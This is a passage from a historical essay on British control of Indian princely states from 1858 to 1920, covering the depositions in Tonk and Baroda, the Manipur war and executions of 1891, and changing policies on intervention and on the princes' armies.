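Mountstuart Grant Duff, the minister who replied, said the Nawab was not a British subject, so no British court could have tried him. He said the government had taken political action against a semi-independent ruler who had waged a private war and broken the peace. He asked whether, if a greater prince had done the same on a larger scale, the House would have insisted on showing him the witnesses' statements before sending an army against him. He added that the Nawab's agent had cross-examined witnesses and that separate authorities had examined the case seven times.

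This position was consistent but uncomfortable for the princes, who valued being outside the jurisdiction of British courts. Grant Duff used that independence to explain why the Nawab had no right to a trial.

### Baroda: eighteen months to reform

The deposition of the Gaekwar, the ruler of Baroda, attracted much more attention. Baroda was one of the great Maratha states, and its territory in Gujarat was interspersed with British districts. Malhar Rao became Gaekwar in 1870 when his brother, Khande Rao, died. Khande Rao had suspected Malhar Rao of plotting to murder him and had kept him confined since 1863.

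Colonel Robert Phayre arrived as Resident in March 1873 and soon reported serious misgovernment. *Report by the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook*, a confidential paper written two years later, describes the cases. Khande Rao's former minister had died in prison, supposedly of poison, and his body was burned immediately, which made an investigation impossible. Another man had died after being flogged in the streets. Khande Rao's widow said she was in danger, and Northbrook's government believed her enough to make Malhar Rao personally responsible for her safety.

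In the winter of 1873 a commission under Sir Richard Meade, an experienced political officer, examined Baroda's whole administration. It found that officials tortured people, revenue collectors used barbarous methods, the Gaekwar took payments for appointments, and women had been abducted for forced labour in the palace. It also found that the Gaekwar had treated bankers and traders arbitrarily, made sudden cuts among the military class, and persecuted his brother's relatives and dependants.

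The commission did not recommend deposition. The government based its right to intervene on a treaty of 1802 and a British governor's letter of 1820. It gave Malhar Rao until the end of 1875 to reform, warning that he would otherwise lose his throne. It also made him dismiss the ministers the commission had blamed, but let him choose his own chief minister. He appointed Dadabhai Naoroji, who had petitioned Parliament to make it easier for Indians to enter the civil service.

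The reforms had little chance while Phayre remained. Northbrook admitted that Phayre had treated both the Gaekwar and Naoroji without consideration and had acted against instructions, but he had kept Phayre on because removing him might have weakened the warning. The trouble arose partly because Phayre reported to the Government of Bombay, which gave him very different orders from the Viceroy's, as The Spectator noted when the official papers came out. On 2 November 1874 Malhar Rao asked for a new Resident. Northbrook agreed, and dismissed Phayre when he refused to resign.

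### The poisoning charge and the commission of six

About a week after the Gaekwar made his request, Phayre found what he believed was poison in his sherbet. Malhar Rao visited him later that day, but Phayre said nothing about it. According to ThePrint, when the news reached the palace by other routes, the Gaekwar blamed "some bad man" and offered to help prove the criminal's guilt. Phayre was already confident that Malhar Rao was guilty, though he had no evidence that Northbrook could accept.

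Sir Lewis Pelly, the new British representative, brought in police from Bombay. In December two Residency servants, Raoji and Narsu, confessed to the attempt and said the Gaekwar had personally incited them. Raoji confessed after being promised a pardon, but Pelly had told Narsu to expect none. The government's lawyer in Bombay thought the evidence would convict the Gaekwar if it survived cross-examination. The government's lawyers in Calcutta thought it was strong enough for a trial, but they doubted the witnesses and raised the possibility of a conspiracy against the Gaekwar.

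Northbrook decided that a fair inquiry was impossible while Malhar Rao ruled Baroda. In January 1875 British troops arrested him, and Pelly took over the government. Northbrook called this "an act of war, carried out by superior force", and wrote that it had no legal basis. He also announced that Baroda would return to Indian rule whatever the inquiry found, because he knew that many princes still did not believe British promises not to annex their states.

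He chose three British and three Indian commissioners. Sir Richard Couch, the Chief Justice of Bengal, presided. The other British members were Meade and Philip Melvill, an official with judicial experience. The Indian members were Sindhia, his former minister Sir Dinkar Rao, and the Maharaja of Jaipur. Holkar approved of the inquiry but declined to serve. The commission sat in public from 23 February to 31 March. Serjeant Ballantine, a leading London barrister, defended the Gaekwar.

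Opinion among the princes at first favoured the government but turned against it during the hearings. Northbrook partly blamed newspapers in India and England that openly called for annexation. He also thought people pitied a ruler who had to face servants in court as if they were his equals. Sindhia felt this so strongly that he asked permission to arrange an abdication while he was still sitting as a commissioner. Besides the poisoning charge, the commission was investigating whether the Gaekwar had paid Residency servants for information. Northbrook believed other princely courts did the same, so this part of the inquiry alarmed them.

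The three British commissioners found Malhar Rao guilty, as Buckland recorded in his *Dictionary of Indian Biography*, but the three Indian commissioners did not. The Spectator's *The Trial of the Guicowar* argued that the government now had to restore him as Gaekwar. It accepted that the Viceroy could have decided the matter privately, as a political question, but argued that because he had chosen a public trial, the failure to convict was an acquittal. If he deposed Malhar Rao anyway, it warned, every prince would conclude that anyone accused would be punished, and the next arrest would meet "a desperate and sanguinary resistance".

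### Deposed for misrule

Northbrook's government read the evidence and decided unanimously that the charges were true. Ministers in London agreed to depose Malhar Rao but would not rely on the divided commission. According to *Minute by His Excellency the Viceroy*, a paper in the Qatar Digital Library, they told Northbrook to base the deposition on "general grounds". In the proclamation of 23 April 1875, printed in the Times of India's *Deposition of the Gaekwar of Baroda*, the government expressly declined to assume that the Gaekwar had tried to poison Phayre. It deposed him for notorious misconduct, gross misgovernment and inability to reform.

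But Malhar Rao still had eight months in which to reform, so the Spectator's *News of the Week* said that the decision seemed to involve a breach of faith. Northbrook's minute, written two days earlier, answered a different objection, that if misrule was reason enough, the government should have deposed Malhar Rao sooner. Northbrook argued that an earlier deposition would have looked premeditated, but this did not explain why the government could cut short the period of grace. He also wrote that his government had seen no sufficient reason to reconsider it until somebody tried to kill Phayre. The poisoning charge had evidently decided the matter, although the proclamation disclaimed it. The disclaimer spared the government from openly overruling its Indian commissioners, but it also left Malhar Rao condemned for an offence that nobody had proved.

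The government left Baroda's treaties unchanged and confirmed its adoption sanad of 1862, but the succession it then arranged fell outside the sanad's terms. The sanad covered only rulers without natural heirs, and Malhar Rao had a son, born five months after his marriage. The proclamation excluded all of Malhar Rao's descendants. Khande Rao's widow, Jamnabai, had asked to adopt an heir, and the government agreed on condition that it chose the boy. It selected a twelve-year-old from a distant branch of the family, who became Sayaji Rao III. The proclamation presented the adoption as a reward for Khande Rao's loyalty in 1857.

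Sir Madhava Rao, a former dewan of Travancore who was then working for Holkar, became dewan of Baroda. He had already told Northbrook that he entirely agreed with the government's course. He would run the state on instructions from the British agent until the boy grew up. Malhar Rao went to Madras by special train, with an allowance that Baroda had to pay.

### Manipur: a coup and a failed arrest

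Manipur was a small hill state between Assam and Burma. Its throne passed from brother to brother before going to the next generation, so a ruler's most likely rivals were the brothers who lived in his palace. On the night of 22 September 1890, some of Maharaja Surachandra's half-brothers attacked him there. He fled to the British political agent, Frank Grimwood, and left the next day for British territory. His heir, Kulachandra, took over as regent. Another brother, Tikendrajit, the Senapati, or army commander, was the most powerful man in the new government.

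Grimwood reported that Tikendrajit was the most popular of the brothers. His superior James Quinton, the Chief Commissioner of Assam, recognised Kulachandra as regent and advised against restoring Surachandra. Quinton thought a restoration would need a strong British force and would probably lead to repeated revolts. For four months the Government of India did not object. Then on 24 January 1891 it told Quinton that Tikendrajit was a traitor and that it was inclined to restore the old Maharaja. Quinton protested, and the government settled on a compromise. History Today's *Disaster in Manipur* explains that the government would confirm Kulachandra as ruler but banish Tikendrajit, because he had led the coup and would remain the real power if he stayed.

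Lord Ripon, who had been Viceroy when the British handed back Mysore, attacked this decision in the House of Lords that June, according to Hansard. He accepted the government's right to settle the dispute, since both sides had appealed to it, but objected that it had neither restored the old ruler nor accepted the new one. He argued that the compromise required force and still failed to uphold the Maharaja whom the British had recognised. Ripon said he would have told Kulachandra openly that recognition depended on removing his brother, and offered to help if Kulachandra could not do it alone.

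In the Commons, Sir William Harcourt complained that ministers in London had known almost nothing. The official papers began with a telegram of 19 February, five months after the coup, in which the Secretary of State asked what had happened. On 15 April, after the disaster, he telegraphed again to ask whether the Viceroy could keep him more fully informed. Hansard reports that Harcourt also found no sign that either Grimwood or Quinton had suggested removing Tikendrajit before the government in Calcutta did.

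Quinton reached Manipur on 22 March with a force of Gurkhas and no artillery. He kept his orders secret and summoned Tikendrajit to a durbar, where he planned to arrest him. Tikendrajit stayed away. Ripon found that former officials disagreed about such arrests, and he thought the British should avoid them except in very unusual circumstances.

On 24 March the troops attacked Tikendrajit's palace but failed to capture him. The Manipuris fired on the Residency until Quinton went out under a truce with Grimwood, Colonel Skene, two other officers and a bugler. A Manipuri speared Grimwood. Cambridge University Library's *extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'* describe how the Manipuris held the others in the durbar hall for two hours before the public executioner beheaded them. The surviving British troops retreated to Assam. The Spectator had predicted such resistance in 1875,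 though nothing suggests that Tikendrajit had Baroda in mind.

### The war, the trials and the regrant

Three British columns converged on Manipur in April. FIBIS's *Manipur War* dates the campaign from 31 March to 27 April. The only serious fight on the march was near Palel, where the column from Burma surrounded about 200 men and killed 193 of them, according to Cambridge University Library.

British officers tried the princes and sentenced Kulachandra and Tikendrajit to death. The Viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, refused to hear their counsel in person. When asked in the Commons what law allowed this, a minister replied, according to Hansard, that the government was "not tied by precedent, ordinance, or statute" in dealing with them. One member had already asked ministers to urge that the princes be spared until Parliament's questions about the facts were answered. According to a history published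 by Penguin India, Queen Victoria also opposed hanging Tikendrajit because it would cause bad feeling throughout India, but Lansdowne threatened to resign.

Lansdowne commuted Kulachandra's sentence to transportation to the Andaman Islands. The Caravan's *Tikendrajit Singh* describes the public hanging of Tikendrajit on the polo ground at Imphal, the capital, on 13 August 1891. The British hanged an elderly minister, the Thangal General, the same day, and *British Casualties* (2015) lists others they hanged for their part in the killings.

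The British declared Manipur forfeit to the Crown, which gave them a claim to annex it, but they instead granted it to Churachand, a child from another branch of the dynasty. He was eight according to Penguin India, or five according to Lost Footsteps' *1890*. His sanad of September 1891 made him Raja, a lower title than his predecessors' Maharaja, with a salute of eleven guns. The throne would pass from father to eldest son, ending succession by brothers, and each new ruler needed British approval. Manipur would also pay an annual tribute.

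The most far-reaching condition was that the grant would last only while the Raja and his successors readily carried out British orders about administration, the hill tribes, the armed forces and anything else in which the British chose to intervene. The Maharaja of Mysore had received a list of conditions that he could, within limits, rely on, whereas the Raja of Manipur had promised to obey whatever orders the British later gave. British officers governed in his name until 1907.

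### The resolution of August 1891

The princes' counsel argued in writing that if Manipur was a separate state, its rulers owed the Queen no allegiance, and their resistance to troops who had attacked a palace was not rebellion. Officials had preferred to leave the question of Manipur's status open. According to Hansard, an MP asked in Parliament whether any record showed that a ruler of Manipur had accepted the relationship the Company described in 1852, when it called itself his pledged protector.

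The Government of India answered in a resolution dated 21 August 1891, eight days after the hangings. It declared that "the principles of international law have no bearing" on its relations with the Indian states under the Queen's suzerainty. It reasoned that British supremacy implied that the states were subordinate, so it could order anyone whose presence it found objectionable to leave a state, and had been entitled to remove Tikendrajit. It held that armed resistance to the order was rebellion, and that the princes could no more plead self-defence than a man in British India who fought a policeman carrying a warrant.

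On this reasoning, Manipur's rulers were subordinate because Britain was supreme, so it did not matter whether they had accepted the change of 1852. The resolution also applied far beyond Manipur. The rulers of Hyderabad and Gwalior, states that had signed treaties of alliance with the Company, could read in it that international law did not cover them.

The change had been coming for some time. Lee-Warner noted that Parliament had described the princes as "in alliance with" the Queen in acts of 1861 and 1876, but as under her suzerainty in 1889. He himself defined the tie between the states and the Crown largely by what it was not, holding that it was neither international, feudal nor constitutional.

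The resolution fits awkwardly with the earlier cases. Grant Duff had defended deposing the Nawab of Tonk on the ground that he was not a subject and could not be tried, and Northbrook had described arresting the Gaekwar as an act of war, which one state commits against another. In 1891 the government tried two princes for their lives as rebels while telling Parliament that no statute bound it in doing so. It thus held them to a subject's duty to submit without giving them a subject's right to be tried in a regular court.

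### Why the British did not annex

By 1891 the procedure was familiar, though in Manipur a war came before the trial:

| | Tonk | Baroda | Manipur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Complicity in killing a vassal's men | Misrule, then attempted poisoning | A coup, then the killing of British officers |
| Inquiry | Two political officers | Two commissions, the second half Indian | Trial by British officers after the war |
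| Removal | Exile at Benares | Exile at Madras | Execution or transportation |
| Successor | The ruler's son | A boy of twelve from a distant branch | A small boy from another branch |
| Government in the meantime | Council of regency | A dewan under the British agent | British officers |

None of these inquiries bound the government, which both made the accusation and decided the case. The government could also gain from a deposition without annexing the state. A child on the throne gave it years to reorganise the administration and educate the new ruler. In Baroda and Manipur, the government chose the child. It may have wanted a boy it could train, though an adult claimant would also have brought his own followers and quarrels.

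Manipur was the hardest test of the promise not to annex, because the British had lost a Chief Commissioner and had conquered the country. But it was poor and remote, and annexation would have added little except the cost of a permanent administration. The government had also helped to cause the disaster by botching an arrest, which Ripon and Harcourt were criticising in Parliament. If it had then taken the state, princes elsewhere could have suspected that the arrest was a pretext.

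The other princes' reaction seems to have mattered most. Harcourt told the Commons that the great princes watched anxiously how the British treated even the smallest state. According to Hansard, a peer had asked ministers in April to keep to the principles laid down after the revolt, which he credited with India's long internal peace. Northbrook had reasoned the same way about Baroda, where the revenue was much more tempting. In both cases officials valued the confidence of several hundred rulers more than the gain of another province.

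That confidence had suffered anyway. Sir John Gorst, who spoke for the India Office in the Commons, suggested that the government had wanted to remove Tikendrajit because he was able and independent, and that governments had always preferred mediocrity. Ripon protested strongly in the Lords. He thought Gorst had exaggerated Tikendrajit's ability and did not want the Viceroy's friends to use such a defence. A prince who believed Gorst could feel fairly sure that his state would survive him, but he had a new reason to avoid looking too capable.

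## How closely the British supervised the princes, 1858–1920

Most princes experienced British power through a Resident's advice, the choice of a chief minister, the schooling of an heir or a railway line where British law applied, rather than through any serious threat to their thrones. British pressure varied from state to state and from one Viceroy to the next. Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, expected princes to ask his permission before going abroad. In 1909 his successor, Lord Minto, announced that Britain would rarely interfere in the princes' internal affairs.

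### Advice and ministers

A Resident could seldom give a ruler direct orders, but a ruler who needed British help had to take British advice with it. In 1875 a group of Hindu devotees called Sidhs tried to force concessions from Bikaner, a desert state in Rajputana, by threatening to bury themselves alive. Lee-Warner recorded that the Government of India left the Maharaja to deal with them for as long as he could. If he asked again, it would help him, but the political agent would look into the Sidhs' grievances and advise him to redress any that were genuine.

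The British also wanted a say in who governed under the ruler. In 1800 the Company had promised the Nizam of Hyderabad that it had "no manner of concern" with his servants. Four years later it pressed him into accepting its choice of chief minister, according to the Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry into relations with the princes. The practice continued under the Crown. In 1877, when Salar Jung was governing Hyderabad for a child Nizam and campaigning for the return of Berar, the British made him accept a rival nobleman as co-regent.

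Officials preferred experienced dewans they already knew, and a few moved from state to state, such as Sir Madhava Rao, who served in both Travancore and Baroda. Sashiah Sastri, his successor in Travancore, became dewan of Pudukkottai in 1878. But a dewan acceptable to the British did not necessarily do what they wanted. In *The Power Behind the Throne*, a study of the years 1870 to 1909, Keen (2003) found that dewans and their bureaucracies increasingly outmanoeuvred the political officers. About 70 per cent of these officers came from the army, and they had no special training in administration or diplomacy.

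### Minorities and schools

The British had the most control over a state when its ruler was a child. Lee-Warner wrote that the British listened to the boy's family but gave it no right to intervene, and made whatever arrangements they thought best for the ruler and his subjects. They also considered it their duty to educate the boy to rule.

Ganga Singh became Maharaja of Bikaner in 1887, aged six. A council under the British political agent governed until he received full powers in 1898. In 1893, when he was twelve, the state agreed to suspend minting its own silver coins. He attended Mayo College at Ajmer, one of several boarding schools the British had promoted for the sons of princes, and then studied under an English tutor.

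Other princes came of age and found that regents had made similar concessions in their names. The Indian States Committee described this as one of the princes' greatest grievances. In 1917 the Government of India tried to address it with a resolution on how officials should administer a state while its ruler was a minor.

Keen argued that the British put great effort into a prince's childhood and then neglected him as an adult. They taught him to admire efficient, accountable government, and in his absence they built a bureaucracy that could run the state without him. Once he took over, his political officer had little backing from Calcutta to do more than keep the peace between ruler, ministers and officials. Many princes turned to palace favourites and set up parallel administrations they could control. Keen agreed with the historian Robin Jeffrey that much of what the British called misrule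 came from this impossible position. Her argument suggests that closer supervision in childhood could leave a prince less capable as an adult, though it does not excuse the worst rulers, some of whom had no Western schooling.

### "Not of lands but powers"

In 1861 The Spectator predicted that the British would annex the princes' powers to control trade, make law and execute people without trial, and that the princes would end up as peers.

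The British taxed salt heavily and did not want cheap salt coming in from the states. In 1870 they leased the great salt works at Sambhar Lake from Jaipur and Jodhpur, and in 1879 they signed agreements that closed most of the other works in Rajputana in return for annual payments. They also encouraged the states to abolish duties on goods in transit. Kolhapur adopted free trade in 1886, and other western states followed. Lee-Warner noted that the British generally obtained these changes by agreement. But many states still collected their own customs duties in 1920.

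The British moved cautiously on coinage too. Lee-Warner found no general claim that the states must use British money. A state could run a mint only at its capital and only for its own needs. It could not reopen a disused mint, as the government told Balasinore in 1885. Hyderabad kept its own currency throughout.

Every state had to cede jurisdiction over any part of the main railway system that crossed it. A man accused of theft on a train in the middle of a prince's territory came before a British court, even if he was that prince's subject. British courts also had jurisdiction over military cantonments in the states and over British subjects anywhere in them. In some states the political agent heard appeals against death sentences that the ruler's courts had passed on his subjects, but the largest states kept the power of life and death.

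Residents did not generally impose British legal codes, and a dispute in the 1860s helps to explain why. British officers had largely taken over criminal cases in the many small states of Kathiawar, a peninsula in western India. *Jousting Over Jurisdiction* (Saksena 2020) describes how the Bombay government decided unanimously that Kathiawar was British territory. Colonel Durand, the former agent at Indore and by then Foreign Secretary of the Government of India, agreed, but Sir Henry Maine, the legal member of the Viceroy's council, disagreed. In a minute of March 1864, Maine argued from his view that sovereignty was divisible that the Kathiawar chiefs, though not independent, had kept a few rights, including immunity from foreign laws. Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State, accepted this view in December.

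Maine's minute protected the chiefs from British legislation, but it also explained how they could lose their other powers one at a time and still count as sovereigns. Maine said that the British could interfere to improve the administration, provided they left this immunity intact.

Officials then used precedent to widen British authority. Charles Aitchison, who compiled the treaties, set each one in a history of the state's dealings with the British, and his successors argued that later decisions could override the text. Charles Tupper, a Punjab official, collected the leading cases in a four-volume manual, *Indian Political Practice*, where he ranked "usage", meaning what the British had done in practice, above treaties and statutes. The Government of India had similarly held in 1877 that a long practice could override a written claim if the other side had accepted it, so a prince who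 failed to protest might lose a right. But the government kept Tupper's manual confidential, so princes could not look up the precedents that officials would use against them.

Some princes protested. In 1882 the Maharaja of Keonjhar, in eastern India, objected when the British told him he needed a licence to catch wild elephants in his own forests. He said that his right to them was absolute and that British Indian laws did not apply in his state. Travancore disputed British claims to try Europeans who committed crimes there, and Baroda disputed control of telegraph lines. Ian Copland, a leading historian of the princes, had described how officials' legal manoeuvres stripped the states of much of their sovereignty. Saksena added that the princes' lawyers and ministers argued, with limited success, that a ruler's authority was complete within his territory.

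The Spectator had therefore predicted the method better than the result. It did not foresee that railways and telegraphs would spread British authority in the states more than legal codes would. It also wrongly predicted that the princes would become peers. By the late 1920s, 40 of the 108 leading states had high courts more or less on the British model, and 34 had separated judges from executive officials. But most princes still ruled in person, which no English lord could do.

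### Lee-Warner's six grounds for intervention

Lee-Warner tried to work out from published cases when the British could interfere in a state for its own good. He found six grounds, which he thought applied to every state, whatever its treaty said. One was misrule, and the best-known case of interference on that ground was Baroda.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| To recognise a succession or settle a disputed one | In 1891 the ruler of Ali Rajpur died without an heir. The government chose his cousin and declared that he ruled by its selection, not by kinship. |
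| To prevent the break-up of a state | In 1884 the government stopped the family of Katosan, in Gujarat, from dividing the chiefship, although custom let them divide private property. |
| To suppress rebellion | In 1890 British troops restored the Nawab of Cambay after a mob drove him out. |
| To stop gross misrule | The commission of 1873 investigated Baroda. |
| To stop inhuman practices | The government punished several rulers after 1868, including one who had ordered a thief's hand and foot cut off. |
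| To secure religious toleration | Lord Ripon told Holkar of Indore that he could not interfere with Canadian missionaries worshipping on their own premises. |

In Cambay the British used an uprising as an opportunity to intervene against misrule. The people had risen against an oppressive minister, and the Nawab asked the Bombay government for troops. It agreed on condition that he accept whatever followed. The troops dispersed the crowd with some loss of life, and the Governor, Lord Harris, then told the Nawab that Britain would not enforce obedience to an authority that served only to oppress. The Nawab regained his throne, but Harris made him hand full powers over the administration to a British officer for a fixed period.

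Lee-Warner added a second class of intervention, for the benefit of British India. It covered railways, coinage and the trial of Europeans, and a state might have to accept some loss. He admitted the difficulty that Britain, the stronger partner, decided whether interference was justified.

He meant his list partly as a restraint on what he called impatient reformers. Misrule had to be gross to justify intervention. He quoted Sir John Malcolm, a Company official who had signed many of the early treaties, against interfering merely because people might be better off under British rule. That would have ruled out some of Dalhousie's reasoning. But "gross" had no fixed meaning, and the government still judged whether its own interventions were justified. The list was also drawn from cases in which the British had already intervened, so it justified past interventions better than it limited future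 ones.

### From Mayo to Curzon

Canning had reserved a right to correct serious abuses. Lord Mayo, Viceroy from 1869 to 1872, turned this into a bargain. At a durbar at Ajmer in October 1870, he told the princes of Rajputana that Britain expected good government in return for supporting them in power.

In the same year, the ruler of Alwar and his nobles came close to civil war. Mayo's government made the ruler promise in writing to accept its arbitration unconditionally. The concessions to the nobles then appeared to come from him, which preserved his authority and spared the British from guaranteeing anything directly to his subjects. A few years later, Lord Northbrook gave the Gaekwar of Baroda the moral argument for such interference. He wrote that he would not use British troops to protect anyone "in a course of wrong-doing", because a government that upheld a bad ruler shared the blame.

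These principles did not produce constant supervision. Thomas Metcalf called the last decades of the nineteenth century a golden age for the princes. Keen thought this too generous, since British support for adult rulers often meant only occasionally arbitrating between court factions. She attributed the inconsistency to a shortage of men and money and to the need to keep the princes loyal. Lee-Warner worried more about too much interference. *The Protected Princes of India*, an 1894 Spectator review of his first edition, quoted his warning that the danger of the period came from "benevolent coercion", as reforming ideas spread from British India into the states.

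Curzon arrived five years later and gave political officers the official encouragement that Keen found they had lacked. He said that a prince must be the servant of his people as well as their master, and he expected to find him at work. A circular of 1900 required princes to get the government's permission before travelling to Europe and called frequent absence a failure of duty. Many felt they were being treated like schoolboys and resented it. In 1903 the ruler of Indore abdicated under British pressure in favour of his young son.

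The famine of 1899 also pushed Curzon towards intervention, because it overwhelmed the administration of many states. According to the Indian States Committee, the British had to take over relief work there to save lives and to keep starving people from wandering into British India.

The Berar lease had less to do with good government. The Nizams had wanted the province back ever since they handed it over in 1853. In 1902 Curzon persuaded the Nizam to lease it to the British permanently for 2.5 million rupees a year, though the Nizam remained its sovereign in name. Curzon thus secured a large and fertile province without breaking the promise not to annex. When the next Nizam asked for its return in the 1920s, the Viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that no Indian ruler could justifiably "claim to negotiate with the British Government on an equal footing".

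### Minto and the retreat from interference

British officials began to turn against Curzon's methods within a year of his departure. The historian Stephen Ashton recorded that in October 1906 Lord Lamington, the Governor of Bombay, urged Minto to relieve the princes of "so much Government supervision and interference".

Minto announced the change at Udaipur on 3 November 1909, saying that British policy, "with rare exceptions", was not to interfere in the states' internal affairs. (A question in Parliament gave the date of the speech as a week later.) He wanted to avoid general rules because the states differed so much, and he opposed forcing British methods of administration on them, especially while a prince was a minor. Political officers were to explain the princes' feelings to the government as well as the government's wishes to the princes.

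Minto kept nearly all the powers his predecessors had used. He repeated that because Britain had guaranteed the princes' security, it had some responsibility for how they governed and would not be "an indirect instrument of misrule". Harris had said much the same to the Nawab of Cambay, and Northbrook to the Gaekwar. Minto also reserved control of railways, telegraphs and other imperial services. He had promised to use British power less often, a real concession, but the Viceroy still decided when to use it.

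A month later an MP asked whether political agents would receive instructions to stop pressing British methods on the states. The minister replied that the Secretary of State knew of no need for such instructions and would leave the matter to the Government of India (Hansard, 1909). The effect of the speech therefore depended a good deal on the officer at each court.

Minto's successor, Lord Hardinge, called the princes "helpers and colleagues" and began to hold conferences with them. The conferences broke with the old rule that states could deal with one another only through the British. In 1891, after the revolt in Manipur, the government had declared that no succession was valid until the British recognised it. In 1917 it accepted that a natural heir in the direct line succeeded as a matter of course, and that the King-Emperor's recognition could follow in an exchange of letters.

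In 1918 Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State for India, and Lord Chelmsford, the Viceroy, published a report on constitutional reform. They proposed a permanent Chamber of Princes, a written code of political practice, direct relations between the important states and the Government of India, and commissions and courts of arbitration for serious disputes. The princes then drew up twenty-three points on which they thought the government had interfered without justification. By 1929 the two sides had settled nine of them.

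In September 1919 Robert Holland, the acting Political Secretary, admitted to a joint committee that officials had built up new doctrines about railways, telegraphs, cantonments and jurisdiction without always asking for the rulers' consent. He said they had not seen at the time how this would affect the treaties, and he called the process benevolent in intention but "to some extent arbitrary". The Maharaja of Keonjhar had made a similar point about his elephants in 1882.

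In October 1920 the government agreed that the Viceroy would normally appoint a commission to establish the facts and advise him before it removed a ruler or took away his powers. Montagu and Chelmsford had suggested five members, including a High Court judge and two princes. The procedure gave an accused ruler the hearing that the Nawab of Tonk had never had, but the commission's advice did not bind the government, just as the inquiry at Baroda had not. In 1926 the Maharaja of Indore, whom the British suspected of involvement in a murder in Bombay, abdicated rather than face a commission.

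### Why the policy changed

The viceroys' temperaments explain some of these swings. Curzon had enormous energy and a low opinion of idle princes, while Minto was easygoing and liked them. But Mayo had demanded good government long before Curzon, and Lamington's letter shows that senior officials wanted a change three years before Minto announced one.

Fear of nationalism better explains the timing. In 1905 Curzon divided the province of Bengal, which led to boycotts of British goods and later to bombings and assassinations. A prince could ban meetings and newspapers in his own state more easily than the British could in theirs. Minto had consulted the leading princes about sedition before he spoke at Udaipur. *The Indian Princes*, a newspaper cable of January 1910, reported that he had written to twenty of them asking for help against it. Because he wanted their help, Minto had good reason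 to stop criticising the princes about their holidays.

The First World War helps to explain why the government conceded so much between 1917 and 1920, after the princes had supplied troops and money. It does not explain the 1909 speech or the start of Hardinge's conferences, which both came before the war. The princes had a further reason to bargain as reform approached in British India, because they feared that elected Indian politicians might one day inherit British powers over their states.

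The effect of the princes' resistance is harder to assess. They had complained for decades with little result, so resistance alone did not change the policy. But once the British needed the princes' help, they answered particular grievances with concessions on minorities, successions and inquiries, which British officials would probably not have thought of unprompted. Ganga Singh of Bikaner, whom the British had raised to be a model ruler, became one of the princes' chief spokesmen and the first Chancellor of their Chamber in 1921.

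### Whether non-interference protected bad rulers

The people of the states had reason to dislike the new policy. British protection had already made it nearly impossible for them to overthrow a ruler. Under Mayo's bargain they could at least hope that a British officer would restrain him. Minto withdrew much of that supervision without giving them a vote, a court or any other means of restraining their ruler themselves. Critics argued that standards of administration then fell, and that by the late 1930s many states were easy targets for nationalist attack.

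The Indian States Committee reported that the British actively intervened in only eighteen cases between 1919 and 1929, nine of them for bad administration and four for extravagance or financial trouble. Three rulers lost their powers. The committee thought this "no bad record", but its chairman, Sir Harcourt Butler, was not a neutral judge, since he had been Foreign Secretary of the Government of India when Minto announced the policy. The low number could mean that the princes were governing well or that the British were not checking. Some princes told the committee that the government should have intervened sooner in some of these cases.

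Defenders of non-interference could reply that close supervision had not reliably produced good government either. If Keen was right, it had often weakened the ruler without putting anyone else clearly in charge. Princes could also reform without being told to. By 1929, 30 of the 108 leading states had legislative councils and 56 had capped the ruler's personal spending. Mysore had created its assembly in 1881, when British India had nothing like it. But the committee admitted that most of the new councils could only advise and that some reforms existed only on paper.

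The British were more willing to defend the princes than to correct them, which weakens this reply. The committee refused to hear in person from associations claiming to speak for the states' subjects, because it considered their grievances outside its instructions, but it let them submit written statements. It also concluded that if a people wanted a different form of government even though their prince had not misgoverned, Britain would have to keep him in place and suggest reforms that met the demand.

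## Soldiers and money from the states

In the 1880s the princes' armies had about 381,000 men and 2,698 guns (Sambyal, *The Origin of Imperial Service Troops and Jammu and Kashmir State*, 2023). Britain's own army in India was smaller even in 1914, when it had about 77,000 British and 159,000 Indian soldiers (The Long, Long Trail, *Despatch from India in March 1919*, 1919). Many of the princes' men were irregulars or palace guards who would have been little use against a European enemy. But the British had seen in 1857 that state troops could hold a road for them or turn their guns on a Residency, and for thirty years they worried more about being attacked by these troops than about losing their help.

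### Keeping the princes' armies weak

After the revolt the British gave up most of the contingents, though they kept Hyderabad's. They also restricted the princes' own armies. Lee-Warner worked out the usual rules from published papers. A state could have enough soldiers for its ruler's dignity, for internal order and for any special engagement with the British. It had to recruit them from its own population, and it could not build up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through the ranks. A ruler needed permission to open an arms factory. If he wanted more than a few weapons, he had to submit a statement of his needs, and the Government of India either supplied them from its arsenals or approved the purchase.

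In 1879 the Eden Commission, a British inquiry into the organisation of the Indian Army, advised that state troops should never receive "arms of precision", meaning accurate modern weapons, and should have as little field artillery as possible, as quoted by Sambyal. It also advised the government never to use or train troops from different states together.

Yet most states had a duty to help the British in war. Udaipur's treaty of 1818 required it to provide troops "according to its means" whenever the British asked. Lee-Warner held that this duty had no limit unless a treaty set one, as in Hyderabad and Mysore. The British could therefore call on many soldiers, but they had deliberately kept those soldiers unfit for modern war.

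### The Russian scare and Dufferin's scheme

In March 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, on Afghanistan's disputed northern border, and Britain and Russia came close to war. Princes from all over India offered Britain their resources. Two years later, during Queen Victoria's jubilee, the Nizam of Hyderabad offered six million rupees towards defending the frontier, and other rulers followed him. Beatson (1903), in *A History of the Imperial Service Troops of Native States*, described these offers as enthusiastic and unanimous. He was a British general writing for the government press, but there is no doubt that the offers were made.

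The government sent an officer, Major Melliss, to find out what the state armies could do. A committee then drew up a plan, starting with the Punjab states because they were close to the frontier. Its members included Sir Frederick Roberts, the commander-in-chief, and Sir Mortimer Durand, the Foreign Secretary. Sambyal cites the view that Roberts wanted state troops to relieve a shortage of men without adding to the Indian government's military spending.

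Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, announced the scheme at Patiala on 17 November 1888. He declined the princes' money and asked for soldiers instead. Rulers with good fighting men would train part of their armies to fight beside British troops, and he promised that no state would have to maintain a larger force than it could well afford. Although the refusal was gracious, a ruler who raised a regiment had to pay for it every year, not just once as with a gift of money.

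### Who controlled the Imperial Service Troops

The first units, called Imperial Service Troops, formed in 1889. Each state recruited and paid its own men and appointed their officers. The British supplied rifles, lent Indian drill instructors and appointed British officers to inspect and advise. Most of these inspectors lived in British territory and toured the states, though some were stationed in Kashmir, which provided the largest force. The units served under British generals on campaign.

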